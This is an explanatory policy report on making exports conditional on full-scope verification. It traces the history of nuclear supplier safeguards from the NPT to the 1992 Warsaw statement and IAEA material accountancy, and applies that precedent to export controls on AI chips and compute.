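# Full-scope verification as a condition of export: the nuclear precedent and AI compute

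## What does it mean to make an export conditional on full-scope verification?

An export is conditional on full-scope verification when the exporting government will license it only if outside inspectors may check all the buyer's activities of the relevant kind, including those that don't use the exported goods. In the established case, nuclear trade, the main supplier governments agreed in April 1992 to sell reactors, fuel and related technology to a country without nuclear weapons only if all its peaceful nuclear activities are open to international inspection (IAEA, *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards*, 1992). Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the chips that train and run advanced AI systems, and Belfield proposed a comparable condition for these exports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024).

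The supplier is the state, or a company under its jurisdiction, that provides the goods, and the recipient is the state or company that receives them. A condition of supply is something the recipient must accept, or the supplier must certify, before the government authorises the export. Some conditions are modest, such as a promise to guard the goods against theft or to ask permission before reselling them.

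"Dual-use" usually describes technology with both civilian and military uses, but nuclear exporters use the term more narrowly. NTI's overview *Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains that the group, an informal body of 48 supplier governments, keeps one list of items especially designed for nuclear use (the "trigger list") and another of "dual-use" items that also have non-nuclear uses. The full-scope condition applies to the trigger list. An AI chip doesn't fit either list well, because its makers design it especially for AI, as a reactor vessel is designed for reactors, but customers use it mostly for ordinary business.

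### The treaty and the inspectors

The treaty behind the nuclear condition is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary summarises its terms. Five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and the treaty leaves them with their weapons for now. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, which renounces such weapons and accepts inspection of its peaceful nuclear work. In return, the treaty affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The parties also promise not to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state without safeguards, though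 they dispute how broad those safeguards must be. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes these terms together as a delicate balance that the parties have long argued over.

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957, more than a decade before the treaty took effect. Its safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. By the IAEA's own count in the early 2020s, about 275 inspectors regularly went into the field, covering more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. They enter a state only under an agreement with that state. If the agency's board finds a breach, it can demand a remedy, suspend assistance and report to the UN Security Council, but it cannot force the state to comply. At the end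 of 2024, according to Maletta and colleagues, 182 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. Of these, 142 also had an Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives the agency more information and access so that it can look for unreported activities.

### A ladder of scope

Conditions of supply differ most in how much they let the inspectors see. The table runs from the narrowest view to the widest.

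| What inspectors check | Nuclear form | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The shipped item | A consignment of fuel, and the plutonium that forms in it | A batch of chips, by serial number |
| The receiving facility | The power station that burns the fuel | The data centre that houses the chips, with any other chips in it |
| The whole company | All the plants of one utility | All the data centres of one cloud operator, in every country |
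| The whole state | All nuclear material in its peaceful activities | All the AI compute under its jurisdiction or control |
| Undeclared activity | A search for plants and material the state did not report | A search for hidden data centres |

Item-specific verification checks only the shipped item or the facility that receives it. Exporters usually required nothing wider until the NPT came into force (IAEA, *IAEA Safeguards*, 1983). Most current ideas for verifying chips are also item-specific. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates counting the chips in a data centre by unique identifier as highly feasible within a year. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes built-in hardware devices that a foreign buyer could use to prove that it is complying with the terms of its export licence.

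Nuclear safeguards agreements bind states, so the company hardly figures in them as a unit of verification. It may matter much more for AI, where one cloud operator can own data centres in a dozen countries. Inspecting all of that operator's sites would be full-scope verification of the company, but it would leave most of each host country unexamined.

When verification applies to a whole state, the legal commitment matters as much as the coverage. The IAEA noted that in the early 1980s, item-specific agreements happened to cover every known nuclear plant in a few countries. Those countries were still free to build an uninspected plant later. A comprehensive agreement removes that freedom because it applies to future nuclear activities as well as present ones. It also covers activities under the state's control outside its territory.

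Even a comprehensive agreement starts from what the state declares. Inspectors can check whether the declaration is true (correctness) and whether it leaves anything out (completeness), but completeness is much harder to establish. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) gives the IAEA's findings for 2022. Of 134 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, the agency could conclude for 74 that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. For the other 60, it could conclude this only for declared material because its evaluation was still under way. Verification methods for AI are only proposals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests satellite and infrared images, the records of firms that equip data centres, checks of building designs for hidden rooms, and inspections of suspect sites.

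The nuclear rule applies to the recipient and does not require verification of everything the supplier does. Some suppliers, such as Canada and Australia, are under comprehensive safeguards themselves because they are non-nuclear-weapon states. The nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept comprehensive safeguards. Each has a voluntary offer agreement, under which it lists some or all of its civilian plants and material and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. According to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT*, they made these offers to soften the complaint that the treaty discriminates. The AI equivalent of verifying the supplier would be for the United States to open its own companies' data centres and training runs to inspectors on the terms it set for buyers. Belfield's scheme goes some way towards this, since every participating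 state would have to follow international safeguards and track its own advanced chips.

### The substitution argument

Why would a supplier care about activities that do not use its goods? Suppose a state has two reactors, each needing 100 tonnes of uranium a year, and mines that yield 100 tonnes a year. The first reactor makes electricity. The second is closed to inspectors, and the state wants it for plutonium, which forms in any reactor's uranium fuel and can be used in weapons once separated. The state has enough uranium for only one reactor, so it runs the first and leaves the second idle.

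Now a foreign supplier sells the state 100 tonnes of fuel a year, on condition that inspectors track all of it. The state loads the imported fuel into the first reactor and uses the 100 tonnes from its mines in the second. The inspectors check the imported fuel going in and the spent fuel coming out, and correctly report that none is missing. But the import has made a weapons programme possible by freeing the mined fuel for the second reactor, and inspecting only the imported fuel can't show whether the state has such a programme. Under a full-scope condition, the state would have to open the second reactor to inspection too, or do without the imported fuel.

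If a state mines *D* tonnes of uranium and its inspected reactors need *C*, it has *D* − *C* left for uninspected use. Importing *M* tonnes for those reactors, up to the amount *C*, raises that to *D* − *C* + *M*, so each imported tonne frees one domestic tonne. The older item-specific rules, in a collection from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), recommend that safeguards follow the fissile material produced and "any materials substituted therefor". This provision covers a state that swaps one batch for another under inspection, but not uranium that was never under safeguards and that the import frees for other uses.

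The real case is India, which agreed with the United States in 2005 to resume civilian nuclear trade while keeping its weapons and a set of uninspected reactors. An opponent of the deal wrote in National Review (2006) that India produced 300 tons of uranium a year, just enough for its power reactors, and that its military plants used another 150 tons a year from a stockpile that would run out within twelve months. On those figures, *D* − *C* was zero, and the military plants' supply would depend on imports. The Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam, quoted by Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association in a Rediff report, advised classing as many reactors as possible as civilian, running them on imported uranium, and keeping domestic uranium for weapons-grade plutonium. But reactors in the military sector could not use imported uranium, as a Rediff interview (2019) later explained, so imports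 could free only the uranium that the inspected reactors would otherwise have used. In *Fissile Materials in South Asia and the Implications of the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal*, Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006) set out to estimate how much extra plutonium India could make as a result.

*Atoms for War?* (Tellis, 2006) makes the main case against the argument. Tellis argues that India had ample uranium reserves for both the largest arsenal it could plausibly want and more than three times its existing and planned heavy-water power reactors. The shortage came from underinvestment in mines and mills, which India was already correcting. He also argues that nearly every resource in a modern economy can partly substitute for another, so selling India oil or cleaner coal plants would also free uranium, yet nobody considers such sales help with a bomb.

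The empirical objection limits the argument but does not refute it. Substitution matters only while domestic supply is the bottleneck, and imported fuel did relax a real constraint for as long as Indian mines fell short, however much uranium remained in the ground. Oil differs from uranium in degree, but the difference is large. Imported uranium replaces domestic uranium tonne for tonne and at once, whereas oil does so only if the state rebuilds part of its power supply around it. The argument therefore still supports inspecting close substitutes for the exported good, which is roughly what comprehensive safeguards cover.

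### From fuel to chips

A government could attach a condition to the sale of an AI chip, to the rental of its processing capacity or to the model trained with it. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and a manufacturer, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, makes it with lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. A cloud operator such as Amazon or Microsoft installs chips by the thousand in data centres and rents out their processing capacity. Customers abroad can use that capacity by remote access, over a network, without importing anything. A model provider such as OpenAI uses it to train an AI model, then sells access to the model or releases the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and allow whoever holds them to run it. Belfield counts one to three companies at many of the early steps, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the nuclear dual-use goods. The key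 firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The count excludes chips that China makes for itself.

The example of the two reactors also applies to chips. Suppose a state has made 10,000 chips and has two projects that would each need 10,000, one a commercial translation service and the other a military project that the supplier wants to prevent. The state imports 10,000 more. Inspectors check every serial number and confirm that the imported chips are used only for translation, but the state uses its own chips for the military project.

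Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would meet this by placing the condition on the state. A country that did not comply with international AI safeguards could not import advanced chips in large quantities. The condition is equally broad, though Belfield proposes it for a different reason, to stop any country from setting itself up as an unregulated "compute haven".

AI chips differ from nuclear fuel in ways that weaken the comparison. A reactor uses up its fuel and needs more, whereas a chip can be reused and can switch from translation to weapons design in minutes. Inspectors who count chips therefore learn where the computing capacity is but little about what it was used for, so a useful account would have to cover use over time. Reuse also gives the supplier less leverage after delivery. Belfield answers that chips go out of date so fast that buyers must keep buying new ones. That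 is true of recipients competing at the frontier, but less so of those content with older hardware.

Renting is the bigger difference, since nobody rents reactors the way they rent computing capacity. The state in the example could hire capacity in a third country through a private firm instead of using its own chips, and inspectors inside its borders would find nothing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the US chip controls of 2022 and 2023 rested on the assumption that it was possible to verify use after sale, detect diversion (here, chips moving on to forbidden users through third countries) and block the cloud route, but provided no means of doing so. It also mentions the loophole of pooling weaker chips. Domestic chips may be worse than imported ones, so they don't replace them one for one as domestic uranium replaces imported uranium, but enough of them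 together can still provide considerable computing power.

Nuclear material is also unusually easy to track. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and give off radiation. Obtaining them in weapon-usable form is also the hardest step towards a bomb. A chip in a crate gives off no comparable signal. The largest data centres are easy to spot because of their size and electricity demand, which helps with monitoring the biggest training runs but much less with smaller jobs.

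### Workable and legitimate

Such a condition has to pass two tests, and the first is whether it is workable. Inspectors must be able to see what they need at a bearable cost, and suppliers must be willing to lose the sale when a recipient refuses, because recipients can avoid the condition if even one supplier drops it. The IAEA worried about this in 1983, when nuclear manufacturers were running at half capacity or less and competing for scarce orders.

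The other test is legitimacy, which depends on what right the supplier has to impose the condition, what the recipient gets in return, and whether the supplier accepts anything comparable itself. Many developing countries that belong to the NPT question the Nuclear Suppliers Group's standing and, Maletta and colleagues report, regard it as a "cartel" that keeps technology from them. Belfield expects a chip agreement to face the same accusation, that it divides the world into states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not. A condition can pass one test and fail the other. A handful of chip-making countries could perhaps enforce one tomorrow without a treaty, while one that every government had agreed to might let inspectors check very little.

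## How did full-scope safeguards become the rule for nuclear exports?

The main nuclear suppliers argued for about seventeen years before they agreed to require full-scope safeguards. Canada pressed for the requirement in 1975, but France, which had refused to join the NPT, resisted it until the early 1990s. Meanwhile, several governments imposed it on their own exporters, and the United States lost a customer to France as a result.

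### Safeguards on the goods alone

The United States kept its nuclear technology secret until 1953, when President Eisenhower offered in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to share it for peaceful purposes. Exports followed, and suppliers set conditions in their agreements with each buyer. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Strulak, 1993) recounts that suppliers later entrusted inspections to the IAEA or, within the European Community, to its nuclear agency Euratom. Some early sales carried no safeguards. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on British archives, says India's CIRUS research reactor had none partly because Canada promised it before the IAEA existed. When India began looking for a power reactor, the United States called a meeting of Western suppliers. These talks, in the 1960s, produced no common rules because France insisted on judging each sale separately.

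The safeguards that the NPT required on exports extended to equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce nuclear material, but the treaty didn't define that equipment. From 1971 a group of 15 suppliers and potential suppliers met in Vienna, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a definition. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, they also wanted export conditions that would allow fair commercial competition. Their list of materials and equipment became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards. The committee attached three conditions of supply:

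- The recipient must not use the supplied material, or material that passes through a supplied plant, for nuclear explosives.
- The recipient must accept IAEA safeguards on that material.
- The recipient must not re-export the goods to another non-nuclear-weapon state unless that state accepts safeguards on them.

Members announced the rules in August 1974, in letters that appear in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974). The rules exempted small quantities, such as less than 500 kilograms of natural uranium to one country in a year. They applied only to buyers outside the NPT, since non-nuclear-weapon states inside it had to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material anyway. Awkwardly, this meant that a state that stayed out of the treaty could buy the same reactor as a member but open only that reactor to inspectors.

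### India's test and the London meetings

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from the Canadian-supplied CIRUS reactor, and called the test peaceful. The United States had supplied heavy water for India's programme. A month after the test, Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

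India's nuclear test was limited evidence for requiring full-scope safeguards. The CIRUS reactor had no safeguards, so India had not defeated item-specific inspection, and applying the Zangger rules to every export would have closed that gap. The case for going further was that a state could use safeguarded imports for civilian needs and free its own unsafeguarded material for weapons, and that the existing rules favored states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

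Kissinger chose a small, discreet meeting of the leading suppliers over a large public conference. Seven governments met in London in April 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada. France mattered most, because US officials thought West Germany and Japan unlikely to take part without it. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that President Giscard d'Estaing said at a summit with President Ford in December 1974 that France would not join the NPT but followed its rules. Giscard was wary of another CoCom, the committee through which Western allies controlled exports to the Soviet bloc, which had taken three years over one sale of electronics to Poland. Kissinger answered that the suppliers would agree only on safeguards, and each could then sell as many reactors as it liked.

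To bring France in, Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, which gave France a veto over requiring full-scope safeguards. He also promised that the group would leave existing contracts alone, and the suppliers later wrote a similar exemption into the 1992 rule.

The veto mattered by September 1975, when Canada wanted suppliers to require safeguards on all of a recipient's nuclear facilities. France called this "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations", according to Vest (1975), *Memorandum from George S. Vest to Secretary of State*, an American report on the meeting. Under Canada's proposal, a country could have become subject to NPT inspections merely by buying a French reactor, and France itself had rejected the treaty. French diplomats also feared that developing countries would see the suppliers as a cartel.

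France offered a substitute, the "contamination principle". The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *U.S. Embassy London telegram 14177 to State Department* (1975) summarises a version in which safeguards would follow any material produced in an exported facility. French officials thought this could achieve the "practical equivalent" of Canada's proposal. But it did not solve the substitution problem, since inspectors would never reach a separate plant running on domestic fuel. Britain had explored a broader version that August, in which safeguards would also extend to every facility through which safeguarded material passed. US officials expected France to dislike that almost as much as full scope. Stewart found that they hoped France might then accept a compromise in which only exports of the most sensitive technology would trigger full scope. This technology was chiefly enrichment, which raises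 the proportion of fissile uranium, and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel.

Before the September meeting, British officials counted four of the seven governments in favour of full scope and two more that would go along if France did. The American position was less firm than this count suggests. The United States had included the substance of full scope in its original proposals, but the State Department's 1975 draft for the suppliers, *Discussion Paper Prepared by the Verification Panel Working Group*, limited the general rule to transferred goods and the material they produced. Kissinger did not want to isolate France after working hard to bring it in. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, nevertheless believed that Kissinger fully supported the Canadian policy, according to *Pages 53-59 from FCO 66758* (2023), a summary of British Foreign Office papers.

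### Principle and commerce

Trudeau complained to Kissinger about "crass business interests" that considered the spread of nuclear weapons unstoppable and so wanted to keep selling. But Canada also had a commercial interest in binding its competitors to strict rules, because a Canadian exporter bound by such rules stood to lose orders to less demanding suppliers. Evidence given years later to the Canadian House of Commons described common guidelines as a way to create a "level playing field" and to stop competition from weakening national requirements.

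France was meanwhile selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant, and West Germany had a large nuclear deal with Brazil. Neither buyer belonged to the NPT. France did take the danger seriously. *Page 36 from FCO 66751* (2023) reports that it privately told the Americans it would require buyers to place any future reprocessing plant under safeguards, even one built without foreign help. But this requirement covered only reprocessing plants, not a country's whole nuclear programme. In March 1976 the French foreign minister could still tell Kissinger that the Pakistani sale respected the principles agreed in London, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976). France cancelled the sale only after sustained American pressure.

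Britain favoured full-scope safeguards but did not require them unilaterally either. In February 1976 a member of parliament asked whether the government would press the view of the IAEA's head, Sigvard Eklund, that suppliers should export nuclear facilities only to NPT parties or to states with safeguards on all their installations. The minister gave an "absolute assurance" that it would (UK Parliament's *HC Deb 18 February 1976 vol 905 c1275* (1976)). Six weeks later the foreign secretary said Britain's own policy was to study each case on its merits and to require safeguards on the exported equipment and material (UK Parliament's *HC Deb 31 March 1976 vol 908 cc514-6W* (1976)).

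### The 1978 guidelines

The seven governments agreed on their guidelines at the end of 1975 without requiring full-scope safeguards. Eight more states joined the group over the next two years, and all fifteen sent the text to the IAEA in January 1978. In the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), paragraph 4 allows suppliers to transfer trigger-list items only when IAEA safeguards cover them. Paragraph 5 commits suppliers to reconsider their common safeguards requirements "whenever appropriate". This commitment was probably what remained of the Canadian proposal, since France would agree in 1975 only to consider full-scope safeguards in future.

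The guidelines went beyond the Zangger rules in two respects. They applied to sales to every non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not it had joined the NPT, and they covered copies of imported plants. If a state imported an enrichment plant and then built another of the same type within an agreed period, it had to accept safeguards on both. The guidelines did not cover a plant of a different and wholly domestic design.

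Some signatories wanted stricter terms. Poland and Czechoslovakia announced in separate letters that they would sell only to non-nuclear-weapon states that had all their nuclear activity under safeguards. The Soviet Union said it would keep pressing other suppliers to do the same. The main opponents were two Western governments, France and West Germany, so the dispute did not follow Cold War lines.

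The Carter administration took office in January 1977, abandoned Kissinger's caution and lobbied for full-scope safeguards. In April, Canada proposed making the guidelines binding, partly by changing "should" to "shall" throughout (*Pages 27-30 from FCO 66912* (2023)). Another British file from that year, *Pages 47-50 from FCO 66911* (2023), describes a softer alternative. The United States would supply a state if all its existing facilities were under safeguards, even through separate agreements for each one, and if it promised advance notice before building an uninspected plant. Brazil could have qualified without giving up its legal freedom to build such a plant. France and West Germany still refused to require full-scope safeguards, and France talked of leaving the group. The full group did not meet again for more than thirteen years after September 1977.

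Accounts differ on why it stopped. Strulak, a Polish diplomat who chaired the group's meeting in 1992, mainly blames the commercial interests of suppliers that did not want stricter conditions. Stewart puts more weight on French policy towards the NPT and on Carter's decision to move the argument about reprocessing to a separate international study. The archives support Stewart's account of France, whose diplomats objected to the treaty and to the appearance of a cartel. Commercial interests better explain West Germany's delay. It had joined the NPT in 1975, so it had no comparable objection of principle, but it did not require full-scope safeguards until 1990.

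The long break also made it harder for suppliers to control unlisted goods. Pakistan was buying ordinary industrial parts for its enrichment programme, including inverters, which control the electricity supply to high-speed machines. These parts were not on the trigger list, so a full-scope condition on listed goods would not have stopped the sales. Britain knew of the purchases as early as 1976. Without a functioning group, it had to approach other governments one by one.

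### National laws and the Tarapur dispute

Instead, countries adopted the condition individually. Canada announced its policy in parliament on 22 December 1976 and notified the agency a week later (IAEA, *Communication Received from Canada Regarding Its New Nuclear Export Policy*, 1977). Canada would make supply agreements only with NPT parties or with countries that accepted equivalent full-scope safeguards (Duncan, *Technical Assistance to IAEA Safeguards*). Australia and Sweden followed in 1977, and the United States, Poland and Czechoslovakia in 1978.

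The United States adopted its version in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 10 March 1978. The Act prohibits exports of nuclear material, plants and sensitive technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the IAEA maintains safeguards on "all peaceful nuclear activities" in that state or under its control (govinfo's *Additional export criterion and procedures*). The test applies "at the time of the export", so it depends on the facts on that date and does not itself require a treaty covering every future plant. This makes it closer to the softer alternative of 1977 than to the later international rule. The Act gave existing customers time to adjust by applying the test to licence applications filed more than eighteen months after enactment (*Additional export criterion and procedures*).

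The licensing procedure published by the U.S. House of Representatives required the executive branch to judge first whether an export would harm American security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency, then had to find that the export met the legal criteria. This division of authority soon led to a crisis over India.

The United States had built two power reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, and had agreed in 1963 to supply their enriched uranium for thirty years. The plant was under safeguards, but other Indian facilities were not, and India refused to open them to inspection. India argued that a 1978 American law could not change the terms of the contract. If Washington broke the contract, India would consider itself free of its own obligations, including the limits on reprocessing Tarapur's spent fuel. If the US government withheld more fuel, it risked losing control over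 the fuel it had already delivered.

In May 1980 the commission refused to license two shipments. Carter overrode it the following month. The House voted to block the exports, but the Senate let them proceed by 48 votes to 46. The dispute continued over later deliveries until 1982, when the United States and India agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. France kept the safeguards at Tarapur and did not require India to open its other plants.

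The Act had not changed India's policy, and the reactors kept running. Its defenders could argue that the United States had at least stopped supplying a country with uninspected plants, and that the supplier that took its place was at fault. But the episode showed that one government could achieve little while another was willing to sell. It also showed that when a supplier applied a new condition to an old contract, the buyer could threaten to drop the safeguards it had already accepted.

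### What changed between 1989 and 1992

Attempts in the mid-1980s to reopen the question of full-scope safeguards among suppliers failed. Japan then made them a condition of its nuclear exports in 1989, and Germany did so in 1990. At the 1990 NPT review conference, the committee on safeguards called on suppliers to adopt the same condition. By then most of the large suppliers had done so individually, and those that had not could win sales that the others had to refuse.

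The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, during and after the Gulf War of 1991, gave suppliers the political impetus to meet again. The programme exposed failures in finding undeclared activities and in controlling dual-use goods, which several members of the group had sold to Iraq in large quantities. Strulak describes the war as the main reason suppliers turned to a "dual-use gap". The same alarm helped the case for requiring full-scope safeguards, although that condition would not have stopped Iraq's purchases, because Iraq belonged to the NPT and already had a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

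The end of the Cold War helped in a similarly indirect way. Moscow had supported full scope since the 1970s. Strulak, who attended meetings in both periods, remembers stiff formality in London and much more openness in the 1990s. The larger effect was on France, which had refused to join the NPT as part of Charles de Gaulle's independent foreign policy. That policy made less sense after the Cold War and, Stewart argues, would have weakened France's credibility on disarmament. By March 1991 France had let other suppliers know that it was ready to move on full scope. It announced in June that it would join the treaty and did so in August 1992.

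The suppliers met in The Hague in March 1991, and US Secretary of State James Baker urged them all to require full-scope safeguards for significant new exports (*Pages 8-9 from FCO 177-95* (2023)). Britain, France, Belgium and Switzerland had adopted this requirement by the time the group was preparing a common policy (*Page 4 from FCO 177-96*). When 27 states gathered in Warsaw in spring 1992, they mostly had to turn overlapping national policies into one rule. British officials still thought this worthwhile because national terms varied and governments had applied them unevenly.

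### The Warsaw statement, clause by clause

The participants adopted the policy on 3 April 1992, and the IAEA circulated the text the following month. Under clause (a), a supplier should authorise a sale of trigger-list goods or technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if that state has a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in force. The agreement must require safeguards on all source material (chiefly natural uranium and thorium) and special fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) in the state's "current and future peaceful nuclear activities".

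The agreement must be in force, not just signed. The word "future" extends the condition to civilian plants not yet built, which the American test of 1978 did not itself cover. The clause does not require NPT membership, so a state could qualify through another agreement of equal breadth. It requires a legal commitment to inspection, but it does not require the IAEA to have concluded that the state has no hidden material. A supplier can therefore satisfy clause (a) without knowing how well inspections have gone.

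Under clause (b), suppliers may make exceptions for a state without such an agreement when they consider a transfer essential to the safe operation of existing facilities. Those facilities must themselves be under safeguards, so item-specific verification still applies. The exception is reasonable because refusing a vital part could endanger people living near a reactor. But each supplier decides for itself what safety requires, and other members have no vote. They can expect only to be told of the intended transfer and, "if appropriate", to discuss it. Russia later relied on this exception to send fuel to Tarapur.

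Clause (c) excludes existing agreements and contracts, though it stresses the importance of bringing all supplies into line. This exemption avoided another dispute like the one over Tarapur, in which a supplier changed the terms of a deal already under way. It also rewarded suppliers that had signed long contracts in time, and the clause set no deadline for them to comply. When the group met in Lucerne in 1993, Russia and Germany disagreed over whether to add one. *Pages 198-201 from FCO 177-1349* records that they settled on "best endeavours". This wording left the timing to the governments that had the contracts.

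Clause (d) lets each supplier add its own conditions, so full-scope safeguards are a minimum. A government can, for instance, demand a right to approve reprocessing or refuse a sale to a state that meets the common standard. This protected stricter national laws such as the American one, but buyers that accepted full-scope safeguards could still face different terms from different suppliers.

The press statement of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) described the policy as covering "significant, new" exports, but the adopted text has no significance test and applies to the whole trigger list. In the text, the group also appeals to exporters outside it to adopt the same policy, since any of them could otherwise supply a refused buyer, as France had done for India. The group added the rule to its guidelines in 1993. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through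 its own export laws (Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?*).

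## How can inspectors verify everything a state does with nuclear material?

A buyer meets the 1992 rule by having a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. Inspection under that agreement works much like a financial audit. The state declares its nuclear material, each plant keeps accounts of what arrives and leaves, and IAEA inspectors compare the accounts with the material itself. This method is fairly good at finding false entries but poor at finding a plant that never appears in the accounts, a weakness the IAEA has been trying to correct since 1991.

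### What the state declares

The state first reports all the material subject to safeguards to the agency, and then reports each change. It also sends the design of every plant, so that inspectors can decide where to measure and where to put cameras. Until 1992 the design was due only 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant. The IAEA's board then changed the rule to require a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one.

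The IAEA's glossary lists some exceptions to the agreement's coverage. The full procedures begin only once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so they don't cover mines and ore mills. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine reactors, if it makes an arrangement with the agency.

States with very little material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the procedures. The original version does not require the state to file the initial report or let inspectors in. The board recognised this as a weakness in 2005 and rewrote the protocol, but fifteen states still had the old text in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency cannot draw any conclusion about such states, as the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda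 item 5(c)* (2026) complained to the board in June, but they still satisfy the export rule.

### Balancing the accounts

The agency and the state divide plants into material balance areas, zones in which the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. A plant that reprocesses spent fuel might have three. Workers receive the fuel, chop it up and dissolve it in acid in the first, separate the plutonium chemically in the second, and store it in the third. The operator records each movement and, usually once a year, takes stock of everything present. The accounts then give a figure for "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

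MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

At most reactors the fuel consists of separate, numbered assemblies, so inspectors can count them, and material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero. Once a reprocessing plant has dissolved the fuel, the operator has to measure liquids in tanks and pipes, and MUF is almost never zero even when nobody has taken anything.

Inspectors check the plant's records against the state's reports, count or weigh items, and send samples to the agency's own laboratory near Vienna. The agency also matches each shipment against its receipt, including shipments between countries. It needs its own measurements because an operator who is diverting material will falsify the records. The operator might overstate what went into the waste, replace real assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant during the inspection.

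The agency uses a unit called the significant quantity to define how large a loss inspectors must be able to find. It is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. How soon inspectors must find the loss depends on how long the state would need to turn the material into metal weapon parts. In estimating that time, the agency assumes that the state has already built the necessary workshops and tested everything else.

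| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Traditional goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235), unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
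| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the IAEA may accept longer detection times in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared activities, because a state without secret facilities could not use diverted material as quickly.

### A plant with eight tonnes of plutonium

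These goals are hardest to meet at a large reprocessing plant. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) gave a figure of 8 tonnes of separated plutonium a year for the plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan. Japanese utilities later estimated 6.6 tonnes, according to SRS Watch (2023). The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% when such a plant closes its plutonium accounts. One percent of 8 tonnes is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

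The 80 kg is a standard deviation. If nothing is missing, MUF will fall within 80 kg of zero in about two years out of three. To keep the chance of falsely accusing an honest operator to 5%, inspectors would set the alarm level at about 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg. For a 95% chance of crossing that level, the real loss would have to be another 1.65 standard deviations higher, at about 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities. A loss of 80 kg would raise the alarm only about a quarter of the time. A loss of 8 kg would raise it about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is missing.

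The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, did the same calculation for a plant handling 6.4 tonnes and got 211 kg. More precise instruments would help, but not enough. If the plant in the example cut its error from 1% to 0.2%, the smallest detectable loss would still be about 53 kg.

Closing the accounts more often helps inspectors detect sudden losses. The plant handles about 670 kg a month, so a 1% error is less than 7 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect a sudden loss of about 22 kg. But an operator could stay below the alarm level by taking a little each month. Adding up the months doesn't fully solve this, because some instruments consistently read too high or too low, and those errors accumulate along with any theft.

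Plant operators and the IAEA have therefore developed near-real-time accountancy, in which they estimate the plutonium inside the process every day or week and run statistical tests for a trend. According to estimates collected by the Office of Technology Assessment, the smallest loss this method can detect is roughly 15 to 30 kg, still enough for two to four bombs. These figures are old, and the operating experience that should have replaced them is still missing. Rokkasho was due to open in 1997, but in September 2026 its completion was still being repeatedly delayed (nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026)).

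### Seals, cameras and pipework

Anyone diverting plutonium also has to carry it out of the building. Early in the process, the acid contains about 2 grams of plutonium per litre, so diverting 8 kg would mean removing some 4,000 litres of intensely radioactive liquid and replacing it with something similar. Near the end, 30 to 40 litres would be enough.

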